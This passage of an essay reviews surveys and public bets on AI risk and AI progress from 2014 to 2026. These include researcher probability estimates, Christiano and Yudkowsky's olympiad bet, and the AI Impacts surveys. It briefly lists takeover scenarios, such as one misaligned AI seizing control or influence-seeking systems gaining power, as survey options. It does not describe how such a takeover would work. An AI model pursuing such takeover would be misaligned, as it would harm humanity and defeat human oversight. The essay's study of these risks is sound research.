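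Bensinger was wrong in the opposite direction. In 2017 he estimated that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim close to the research question. In 2021 only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did. He thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but that he should have been less confident when he repeated his estimate in 2021.

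Both mistakes were possible because opinion was so spread out. Many researchers gave 10% or less, while others gave numbers high enough to pull the average well above what most forecasters expected. Someone who mostly talked to one of these groups would misjudge the other. Even people who worked in the field misjudged their colleagues' beliefs this badly, so outsiders can't expect to work out those beliefs from a few well-known essays.

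Public statements may also have misled people. The commenter with the database ranked Bensinger's results roughly fourth highest among about 15 estimates. Bensinger suspected that pessimists had kept quiet because calling a risk large makes a person sound like a crank, whereas a careful scientist is expected to call it small but worth attention. One researcher recalled feeling uneasy about entering 65%, even on a survey they thought was anonymous, because they expected respected colleagues to enter 10%.

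The commenter replied that three earlier anonymous surveys had also produced lower numbers, so anonymity could not be the whole explanation. Those three might have been low by chance, but the commenter was rightly wary of this explanation because it sounded like reasoning after the fact. Bensinger's own position may also have affected the results. Respondents knew that he worked at MIRI and that he thought the risk was high, and some had just read a forum debate in which he argued that it was.

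### How a catastrophe would come about

One of those anonymous surveys asked for more than a total. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett questioned AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020 and published the results in June 2021, days after Bensinger's. They wrote to 135 people and received 75 replies. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* picked their work out from the many surveys of the time because it asked exactly what the long-term risks were. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then divide the probability among five scenarios and "other":

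- A single AI with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes powerful enough to take over the world, as in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.
- Many AI systems that seek influence gain control of civilisation between them.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
- Developments in AI make a war between humans worse, and the war causes the catastrophe.
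- Somebody deliberately misuses AI.

Because respondents had to assume that the catastrophe would happen, their answers showed disagreement about how it would happen separately from disagreement about how likely it was. Two researchers who both put the total risk at 10% could look identical on Bensinger's form, even if one attributed half of that risk to Bostrom's scenario and the other attributed a twentieth.

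Clarke and colleagues found that researchers disagreed widely about which scenario was most likely. The median estimate was roughly 10% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other", so none was a clear favourite. (Medians of separate answers need not add up to 100%.) Most respondents also had little confidence in their estimates.

The typical researcher in August 2020 therefore attributed only about a tenth of the danger to Bostrom's scenario. Researchers' worries had already spread well beyond a sudden takeover by one AI more than two years before ChatGPT, which is relevant to the charge that people replaced their argument once chatbots appeared. Adamczewski had noticed the same broadening in published essays in 2019. The survey doesn't show what these researchers had believed in 2014, though. It also doesn't show whether they were thinking of systems like GPT-3, because none of the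 five scenarios depends on whether the AI learned from text.

The same researchers gave a median of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time, and a median of 5% for one within 50 years. Bensinger's median was three times the 10% figure, even though his question covered only unintended behaviour, while these estimates also included war and misuse and so should have been higher.

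Several things may explain the difference. MIRI staff made up about 19% of those who named an employer in Bensinger's survey and only 2% in Clarke and colleagues' survey. Clarke and colleagues also approached more governance groups and did not approach OpenAI or DeepMind. Their multiple-choice list had fourteen options below 10%, starting at 0.0001%, but only two above 90%. Bensinger, who let respondents write in their own number, argued that such a list makes low answers seem more normal. Nobody has tested how much this mattered, but the 2016 surveys of AI researchers showed that a question's format can change answers a great deal.

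### The leaders' survey of 2026

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, surveyed its attendees. They described the attendees as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety and related fields, and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication. The median estimate of the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

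The question did not mention AI, and respondents interpreted disempowerment in different ways. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, and added that it might not be bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human values still shaped it, even if no humans like us existed. A third wondered how much control most people have over their lives today. Two people who both answered 25% could therefore have had quite different futures in mind, one much worse than the other.

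The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and half the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Several respondents said they would have given earlier dates for office work alone, because they expected robots to take longer.

That narrow range measures how much the respondents differed from each other, not how unsure each of them was. Individual forecasters can be far less certain than it suggests. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, and Eli Lifland's from 2028 to 2165.

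Attendees also said where the field should spend more or less effort. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), the mean was +0.78 for the danger of people using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state, and −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned towards less. Misalignment already receives a lot of attention, and when total effort is fixed, more work on one problem means less on another, so a negative score isn't evidence that attendees thought misalignment unlikely.

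The organisers did not ask for predictions about language models, and by 2026 it was too late to learn what people had expected before seeing them. In essays for the meeting, some attendees wrote that developers had largely dealt with the worrying behaviour of recent models, while others wrote that current models were misaligned in ways that would be disastrous in more capable ones.

One critic objected to calling these people the leaders of the field. In the critic's view, the organisers had invited people who broadly shared an outlook, given them essays by prominent members of the same circle, and polled them. The critic guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had decided which essays were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them, but did not address the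 choice of guests. Another commenter named five schools of thought outside the circle, including MIRI, the pause movement and academic machine learning. An attendee judged that about half of the five were decently represented.

### Four medians that do not make a trend

It is tempting to put these numbers on a graph and read off how the community's fear of AI rose or fell.

| Survey | Respondents | Event | Deadline | Median chance |
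|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, 2014 | 1,394 readers | Any catastrophe that kills over 90% of people | 2100 | 20% |
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | 75 safety and governance researchers | Existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse | None | 10% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 people working on long-term AI questions | A drastically worse future because AI did not do what its deployers intended | None | 30% |
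| Summit, 2026 | 59 attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |

On such a graph, concern would appear to halve between 2014 and 2020, triple in the next nine months, and fall slightly after ChatGPT. Hardly anyone in the field would consider this an accurate history. The jump from 10% to 30% came from two careful surveys of overlapping groups, taken nine months apart, so a smaller difference between two other surveys is no evidence that anyone changed their mind. Surveys of published AI researchers are easier to compare over time, because AI Impacts repeated the same questions and chose respondents in a similar way.

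The dates are a partial exception. LessWrong readers in 2014 gave a median date of 2090 for the Singularity, and the leaders in 2026 gave 2033 for AGI. The people and events differ, but 57 years is a large gap, and Metaculus forecasts also moved decades earlier over part of this period. The community almost certainly expects advanced AI much sooner than it did in 2014, though nobody can say exactly how much sooner.

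### A shared doctrine?

Critics sometimes write as if the AI safety community had a single doctrine, and the surveys partly support this view. Everyone whose answer the Summit published put the risk at 5% or more, and the typical professional in 2020 and 2021 gave a figure that most people would find alarming.

Much of that agreement comes from sampling. Organisers looked for people who work on catastrophic risk, and few people choose that career if they think the risk is negligible. Disagreement within these groups is better evidence, because selecting like-minded people should have reduced it, yet answers ran from 2% to 98% in 2021 and from 5% to 95% in 2026. Well-known individuals also differed widely in early 2023, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave 2%, Paul Christiano 10% to 20%, and Yudkowsky apparently more than 90%.

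They also differed over the argument itself. The organiser of another survey, on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared people's direct estimates of the probability of catastrophe with the figure implied by their answers to a chain of premises from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The organiser suggested that Carlsmith's argument might cover only about half of the risk people had in mind, but had no way to check this.

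The surveys suggest that people in AI safety agree that the risk is large enough to work on, but don't share a probability, a scenario or a set of premises. MIRI comes closest to a common position, judging by the five staff members who answered in 2021. Critics can fairly hold MIRI to what Yudkowsky wrote, but they need separate evidence before attributing his views to a researcher at OpenAI or Oxford.

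## Bets between researchers on AI progress, 2021 to 2026

People who disagree about AI can struggle to name an event that would show which of them is right. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, looked for one in a long online exchange in November 2021. They found only one usable question, about a mathematics contest for school students.

### Smooth progress or a jump

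Christiano expects AI to improve fairly steadily wherever many people are working hard to improve it. He thinks that before anyone builds an AI that can do AI research by itself, somebody will build one that does it slightly less well, and that these weaker systems will already have changed the economy greatly. His 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* calls this a slow takeoff, although it means that AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky (2021) called it disingenuous to say that the impact comes sooner, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come further in the future.

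Yudkowsky expects AI ability to grow very quickly once it passes a threshold, as he thinks ability did when our ancestors became human. One reader compared his view to a steam locomotive with a missing part, which people can push at 1 km/h but which reaches 100 km/h once somebody fits the part. Another replied that the first steam engines were weak, wasteful pumps, and that engineers took a long time to develop them into a locomotive. This disagreement matters for safety because Bostrom's case for catastrophe depended heavily on a sudden jump.

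The two views differ most about the final stage, when it would be too late to settle a bet. Yudkowsky said he could predict little about the years before it, but he named some events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a doubling of the world economy within four years and $10 trillion spent on training one model. Christiano offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. But Christiano admitted in the discussion under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

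### How they settled on the olympiad

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) usually need complete solutions to about five of the six problems for gold, though in some years four are enough. Yudkowsky suspected that computer theorem-proving was missing one key trick, and said he would not be surprised if an AI won gold in 2024. Christiano put the probability at about 1%. When a reader mentioned that the Metaculus forecast for 2025 was about 8%, Yudkowsky doubled it and said at least 16%.

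Christiano at first gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. He then looked through ten past contests and judged that a very impressive theorem prover would probably miss gold in four, would find it tough but possible in four, and could plausibly win it in two. Within a week, and without seeing any new AI progress, he raised his forecast for gold to 8% and gave 4% to an AI solving the contest's hardest problem. He later said his first numbers were too low because people often overestimate how hard the tasks in their own field are.

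In February 2022 Paul Christiano published his and Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecasts for their bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky would win if, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest could win gold within its time limits. They bet no money, only what Christiano called "epistemic credit", which he measured in bits.

### Bits of credit

One bit of credit doubles the weight an observer gives to one person's views relative to the other's. The credit in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the larger probability divided by the smaller, using the probabilities the two people gave to what happened.

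| Outcome | Yudkowsky's probability | Christiano's probability | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | 16% | 8% | log₂(16/8) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No AI wins gold | 84% | 92% | log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano |

An observer who trusted both men equally would favour Yudkowsky 2 to 1 if an AI won a gold medal, but would favour Christiano only about 52 to 48 if none did. Christiano would have needed nearly eight such failures to cancel one success. The imbalance is fair, because both men thought gold unlikely, so a failure would have been weak evidence. Yudkowsky could expect to gain about 0.05 bits by his own probabilities (0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13), and Christiano about 0.04 by his.

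This score compares only the two of them. Someone who had said 50% would have beaten Yudkowsky by 1.6 bits and Christiano by 2.6. Their Brier scores were 0.71 and 0.85, far worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast, so the gold medal counted against both forecasts, though less against Yudkowsky's. One commenter had posted 30% in advance. *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* records that a LessWrong member went further in early 2023, staking $500 at even odds, but with an extra year of evidence.

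A win for Yudkowsky may deserve less than one bit of credit, meaning less than a doubling of the weight he is given. Christiano first proposed that doubling, but a reader called it far too strong because neither man had spent much time on the question, and suggested a change of about 5%. Christiano largely agreed and moved the remark to a footnote. Another reader believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability higher than Yudkowsky's 16%. Christiano said that this made him uneasy about the bet, since it would mean Yudkowsky's number was not unusual.

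### The results of July 2025

Google's specialised system AlphaProof reached silver standard in 2024 by solving four of the six problems. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* how he would judge a claim of gold. The AI had to submit one proof per problem, got no partial credit, and had 4.5 hours for each day's problems. Its makers could not adjust it after seeing the problems. Christiano also clarified that he meant an AI built before the July contest, whereas Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025. He would have given Yudkowsky's looser version a probability of about 10%, which would have cut Yudkowsky's possible credit to 0.68 bits.

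The ambiguity did not affect the outcome of the bet. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five IMO problems under contest conditions, without tools or internet access, and had written its proofs in ordinary language (*OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*). Google announced its own gold on 21 July. Both models scored 35 out of 42 and solved the same five problems (Willison 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

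Christiano's 4% forecast that an AI would solve the hardest problem fared better. Planned Obsolescence notes that every model failed problem 6 in 2025. AlphaProof solved problem 6 in 2024, but that year it was an algebra problem and problem 3 was combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. In such cases Christiano's rule treated problem 3 as the hardest, and AlphaProof did not solve it. He earned no credit for the forecast because Yudkowsky had not given a probability for the hardest problem.

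In 2022, an olympiad medallist who had also served on a contest jury warned Christiano that his probabilities of 8% for an AI winning gold and 4% for one solving the hardest problem were too close together. The medallist argued that special-purpose programs could mechanically solve most geometry problems and some kinds of equation, so in a favourable year such as 2015 they might score 35 points without being able to attempt the hard combinatorics problem. The 2025 models did score 35 and fail on combinatorics, but they were language models rather than special-purpose programs.

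### What each had said he would conclude

Christiano wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his views. It would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to roughly 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", meaning a sudden one, from 30% to perhaps 50%. The second change implies that he thought gold about 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming as if one was not. Given his overall 8% probability of gold, that works out at 13% with a hard takeoff ahead and 6% without one. By the same arithmetic, four years without gold should have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff only to about 28%.

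Christiano added that he would change his estimate somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems. That happened, so by his own rule his estimate should change by less than the full move from 30% to 50%. Yudkowsky had said that quick success at the olympiad would be a sign that his own view was right, and that huge economic growth would be a sign that Christiano's was, but he didn't say how much either would change his mind.

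### Speed and smoothness

The result is good evidence that Christiano underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics. Before the 2025 contest, he wrote that public progress over four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. The result is much weaker evidence about whether progress comes in jumps, since smooth progress can also be fast.

Christiano wrote in 2022 that his claim about smooth progress covered crowded fields with a trend to extend, and that theorem-proving had attracted little investment and had almost no trend. Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence during the 2021 exchange, when he imagined Christiano explaining away a sudden success by saying that there hadn't been much money in the field. Christiano published the defence more than three years before he lost, so it doesn't look like an excuse made up afterwards. But it does mean that the olympiad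 was never a good test of his view about smooth progress.

Progress towards the medal also looks fairly gradual, with silver one year and gold the next. OpenAI's announcement ordered four mathematics tests by how long they take the best humans: about 0.1, 1, 10 and, for the olympiad, 100 minutes. Models had mastered them in that order. This fits Christiano's picture better than one in which somebody suddenly supplies a missing part, although OpenAI picked the tests afterwards and a different selection might look less tidy. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* calls OpenAI's claim that it used only general-purpose techniques the most impressive part. Christiano had mainly worried that he would lose the bet to a more traditional theorem prover in an easy year.

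Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* warned that some results might generate hype without revealing anything new. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that this happened, based on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Chen rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25, and problem 6 at 50. But a Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US national contest, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The five solved problems were therefore too easy to reveal a new ability, and problem 6 was so hard that failing it ruled out only extremely rapid progress. Epoch AI did see an advance in reliability, because the models had one attempt at each problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

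Epoch AI asked what July 2025 added to what people knew that June. The bet compares July 2025 with November 2021, when both men thought a gold medal was unlikely. Most of the surprise came between November 2021 and June 2025, so the contest could settle a four-year-old forecast while adding almost no new information. After the result, one reader remarked that they had lost track of which underlying views the bet was supposed to test.

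### An offer to people with short timelines

In April 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, two of the three people who later wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, challenged a forum post that gave a more than 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven milestones:

- a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU
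- a score above 90% on MATH without a calculator
- a score above 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark
- olympiad gold, under Christiano's criteria
- a training run that used more than 10³⁰ operations or $1 billion of hardware
- a robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away
- Tesla cars that drive themselves with less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

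They offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of these would happen, either by 1 January 2026 at even odds or by 1 January 2030 at 3 to 1 odds in their favour.

Critics noted that the 2030 version hardly contradicted the post. Barnett and Besiroglu were risking $1,000 to win $3,000, so they could have offered the bet even if they thought AI had a 70% chance of passing two or more milestones. Anyone who accepted needed to think the chance was above 75%, while the post had claimed only 30% for its own scenario. Barnett answered that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should give the milestones a much higher one.

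The post's author replied that an AI might become dangerous by being extraordinarily good at software engineering while robots and self-driving cars still worked badly. In that scenario, he thought MMLU and APPS were the most likely milestones and the two mathematics tests were also plausible. By then he had retracted the post, partly because he found the bet more constructive, but he still wanted the 2026 version at even odds. His reply is a rare dated statement of the order in which language models later progressed, with text and code ahead of physical work. Most researchers in the 2016 survey had expected something closer to the reverse.

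Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, the week OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu on 23 December. Barnett thought he had not technically lost yet but clearly would. Some months earlier, he had come to expect advanced AI much sooner. In hindsight, he thought the bet was a bad one even for someone with long timelines, because he had not studied the benchmarks closely. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, for example, so 80% was a lower bar than it seemed. The loss therefore reflected both a change of mind about AI and some careless drafting of the bet. It had no bearing on another view Barnett had stated at the time, that AI could do well on a handful of benchmarks long before it reshaped the economy.

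### Caplan's exams

Barnett took the optimistic side of his next bet. ChatGPT had earned a D on Bryan Caplan's autumn 2022 midterm exam in labour economics. Caplan took this as a sign of hype, and estimated that at least 95% of new technologies are greatly overhyped. He published the terms of the bet in *AI Bet!* in January 2023. By 30 January 2029, Caplan must give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice and grade it as he would a student. Barnett, who paid his $500 stake in advance, wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five of the exams, and otherwise loses his stake. Barnett can appeal to Alex Tabarrok if he thinks an exam or a grade is unfair.

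Caplan's position lasted about three months. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, he reports that GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. He first suspected that the model had been trained on his blog post about the exam, but knowledgeable friends told him it hadn't. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett had also given GPT-4's answers an A while trying to imitate Caplan's nitpicking.

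GPT-4 got 74 out of 90, another A, on the autumn 2023 midterm, which was a better check because the exam was new. Caplan introduced the result in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* with the biblical story of doubting Thomas. The formal test of six exams may not take place until January 2029, but Caplan has effectively lost the bet. According to Barnett, Caplan had won his previous 24 bets.

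Caplan wrote down his reason as well as his prediction, so readers can learn more from its failure than they could from a number alone. A reader pointed out that someone who always bets against new technologies will be right about 95% of the time but will miss every one that transforms the world. The base rate may be accurate but still be a poor guide once there is direct evidence about a particular technology. Caplan's broader doubt that AI will change the economy soon did not depend on midterms, and he has a separate bet on that.

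### Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a broader bet on 30 December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. The loser gives money to a charity the winner chooses, $20,000 if Brundage loses and $2,000 if Marcus does.

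An ordinary adult can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game within hours. AI must also write legal briefs without inventing cases, produce 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check. The hardest three tasks are to produce books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so AI must manage at least one of those three for him to win. The bet excludes robotics. Judges chosen by both men will decide, and they can count a task as feasible even if nobody has built a system for it, as long as building one would take only about $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work.

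At these odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even and Marcus needs only 9%, and the announcement warns readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. The stakes are also lower than they appear, because both men promised to donate their full amounts whatever happens and losing changes only who picks the charity. Brundage's earlier public statements, which the bet was meant to test, are better evidence of his confidence than the bet is.

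The bet is still open. In an early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people gave Brundage a 17% chance. Forecasters on the same page gave AI a 99% chance of reliably answering questions about a novel before 2030 and a 90% chance of converting arbitrary proofs, so they mainly doubted the deadline and the creative tasks. AI has improved a lot since then, so the 17% is a poor guide to Brundage's chances now.

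Both men worry about very rapid progress. Brundage expects it by default but wants society to have "brakes", so his side of the bet is not a sign that he is relaxed about AI.

### Bets on economic growth

Yudkowsky had said that huge economic growth before the end of the world would be a sign that Christiano's view was right, and in August 2026 five people bet on whether similar growth would occur. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person is at least 15% above the highest level recorded up to a year earlier. It usually grows about 2% a year. Measuring from the previous peak prevents a rebound after a recession from counting.

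MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll. Albanie and Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. The document gives the implied probability of fast growth as 20%, but this is only the probability at which each side would expect to break even.

Even that figure assumes that a dollar is worth the same in both outcomes. Suppose fast growth made everyone twice as rich, and an extra dollar were then worth half as much to each of them. MacAskill would be risking $1 to win $4 that felt like $2, so he would need a probability above one in three. Moll, who would be paying out of greater wealth, could accept the bet while thinking fast growth up to 33% likely. (MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, so his calculation depends on how useful the money would be there.)

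A boom of this size by 2033 would be better evidence for Christiano's view than the olympiad was, because he had predicted large economic effects before superintelligence. A win for Moll and Ho would be harder to interpret, because slow growth until 2034 fits both the belief that AI is an ordinary technology and Yudkowsky's belief that little need happen to the economy before a sudden jump. The bet's terms contain almost nothing about danger. Only humans count as population, so in principle a disaster that killed many people but left production intact would raise output per person and count as fast growth.

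Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made a bet with Caplan that deliberately covers disaster. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, world output is plausibly at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Output would have to grow by about 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years. Karnofsky thinks his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period in history. He breaks even if his chance of winning is one in six, and he trusts Caplan to judge the outcome.

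Karnofsky suspects that AI will have dramatic effects but is undecided about whether they will be good or bad. Someone could take his side of the bet if they thought a boom had a 20% chance and a collapse had none, or if they put a boom at 2% and a collapse at 18%. The bet's wording also doesn't require AI to be the cause. One reader gave Karnofsky about a 10% chance of winning and attributed much of it to the risk of a war that might have little to do with AI.

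A boom can count under these terms without being good for people. Caplan agreed to include production that official statistics might miss, such as misaligned AI systems making enormous quantities of things for their own purposes. If such systems took over the economy while Karnofsky was still alive, he would win under the "feast" half of the bet. If everyone died, he could not collect, because unlike Yudkowsky in 2017, he was not paid in advance. His side of the bet therefore records a belief about the size of AI's effects but not an estimate of the risk.

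## Surveys of AI researchers around the release of ChatGPT, 2022 and 2023

Surveys reach a wider range of researchers than bets on AI progress, which mostly attracted people unusually interested in the question. Two surveys ran in mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. AI Impacts, which ran one of them, repeated most of its questions in October 2023, after researchers had seen both ChatGPT and GPT-4.

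### What language researchers believed

The NLP Community Metasurvey of May and June 2022 is the most direct record of what specialists expected from language models. NLP, or natural language processing, is the field that builds programs to handle human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports answers from 327 people who had recently published at least two papers in the field, about 5% of those who qualified. Respondents agreed or disagreed with each statement, then guessed how many of their colleagues would agree.

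| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |

On the first statement, respondents thought that nearly half their colleagues expected bigger versions of existing models to solve everything, but only about one in six did. This 30-point gap was the largest in the survey. Michael and colleagues suggest that the excited public discussion of scaling at the time did not reflect what most of the field believed. AI safety researchers had also misjudged each other's views in 2021.

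The statement covered any important problem, so someone who expected scaling to solve all but one of them would have had to disagree. The 17% therefore doesn't measure how many respondents foresaw ChatGPT. Half the respondents thought that programs would need explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammar, to solve some important problems, but chatbots have since become very good at language without them. And 30% expected an "NLP winter" within ten years, in which funding and jobs would fall by at least half, but so far both have grown.

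Michael and colleagues also asked whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 36% of respondents agreed. Some who disagreed commented that they would have accepted a milder comparison. Others objected to the idea that AI makes decisions at all, since people choose the training data and decide where to use the system. The word "plausibly" is also vague, because one person might use it for a 1% chance and another only for a chance of 20% or more.

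Fifty-seven percent thought that recent large models were significant steps towards AGI, and they were also more likely to find such a catastrophe plausible. Few records from before ChatGPT connect a person's view of language models with their view of the danger. This one doesn't include the reason for the connection. The statement about catastrophe would cover both an AI that pursues its own goals and a faulty warning system that starts a war.

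### Forecasts that were already out of date

AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey between 12 June and 3 August 2022. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 responses from researchers who had published at the same two conferences, a response rate of 17%. The aggregate forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved only one year, from 2061 to 2060.

The short-range forecasts did badly almost at once. ChatGPT came out less than four months after the survey closed, and the judges Alexander relied on ruled that it met five of the 32 milestones. The median respondent had expected AI to take about five years to sort lists longer than any it had trained on, about five to answer both simple and open-ended factual questions better than an expert, nine to explain a game-playing program's moves, and ten to give good answers to questions with no definite answer. The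 survey required only that leading laboratories be able to build such systems within a year, which they already could, so the right answer for all five was zero years.

AI had already passed some milestones when the survey began, including the poker task, which the median respondent expected in 2027, and the Python task, expected in 2025. Alexander considered whether respondents assumed they had misread the question when asked when AI would do something it had already done. But their answers were no better for the five ChatGPT tasks, which AI had not yet done at the time.

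His own explanation is that people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable. "Six years" suggests that a problem is hard but not hopeless, whatever the year. Someone who thinks this way will say 2022 if asked in 2016, and 2028 if asked in 2022. If AI then does the task in 2023, the first forecast is off by one year and the second by five, although the same habit produced both.

This can be tested because the two surveys were six years apart. If people always predicted dates the same number of years away, every date should have been six years later in the second survey. If they had firm beliefs about dates and learned nothing new, the dates should have stayed the same. Alexander found a median shift of three years, halfway between the two.

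The individual answers in his tables support him in one respect. In 2016, 15 of the 32 median forecasts were exactly ten years away. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years away and six were exactly ten. Careful estimates for tasks as different as running a 5-kilometre race and writing a hit song would be unlikely to produce the same few numbers so often.

Of the 15 tasks that respondents put ten years away in 2016, respondents in 2022 still put only three at ten years and put eight at five. Someone who still believed in the original date of 2026 would have answered four years in 2022, or five after rounding, so respondents as a group roughly kept to their dates for these tasks.

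Alexander's explanation fails for the hardest tasks. The median predicted wait for AI to prove publishable theorems fell from 50 years to 15, and the wait for it to match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition fell from 35 years to five, so the researchers had clearly taken some news into account. The explanation works best for tasks that people in 2016 had thought were close. Nine of these had median dates of 2022 or earlier, and the new respondents put all nine between two and five years ahead. That was sensible for folding laundry, which AI still couldn't do, but not for poker, which it could already play well.

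Respondents seem to have chosen from a few round numbers, guided loosely by how hard a task sounded and what they had heard lately. A median of "five years" in 2022 shows that they thought the task was fairly near, but does not give a precise date.

### The 2023 survey

In October 2023 AI Impacts invited everyone it could reach who had published at any of six leading venues the year before to take a survey, and offered each person $50. Grace and colleagues report 2,778 responses, which made it the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. In little more than a year, the aggregate date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) from 2164 to 2116.

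The change in the HLMI forecast looks real. Researchers from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as the full sample, so the four new venues don't explain it. The question format doesn't explain it either. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years, the format that produces later dates, put HLMI 34 years away, still sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

The forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. The dates for the 32 tasks moved earlier by one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. This may be because each person considered a few tasks separately, whereas the striking thing about ChatGPT was that one program could do so many. The researchers also hadn't become especially confident that HLMI would come very soon. They gave it a 10% chance by 2027, while researchers in 2016 had given it the same chance by 2025.

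### Who replied

Only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. Katja Grace addresses this concern in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in 2025. She notes that the invitation described the survey's topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Her best evidence is the answers of respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious reason to take part out of worry, and their median estimate for extinction or a similar loss of control was 5%, the same as everyone else's.

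This is a good answer to the claim that worried people were more likely to respond. It is a weaker answer to the possibility that people who find the subject silly chose not to respond, because they would be missing from every subgroup. When AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, it gave people who declined a link for explaining why. Only 12 used it, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they opposed the likely effects of such research. Some known differences in response rates would bias the results toward lower risk estimates. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to reply, and those who did reply gave higher estimates.

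*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a self-selected audience at a Harvard event that answered an adapted version of the extinction question. Their median answer before the event began was in the 40–60% range. The researchers' median was 5%, which doesn't seem to reflect self-selection as strong as that audience's.

### A forecast for 2050

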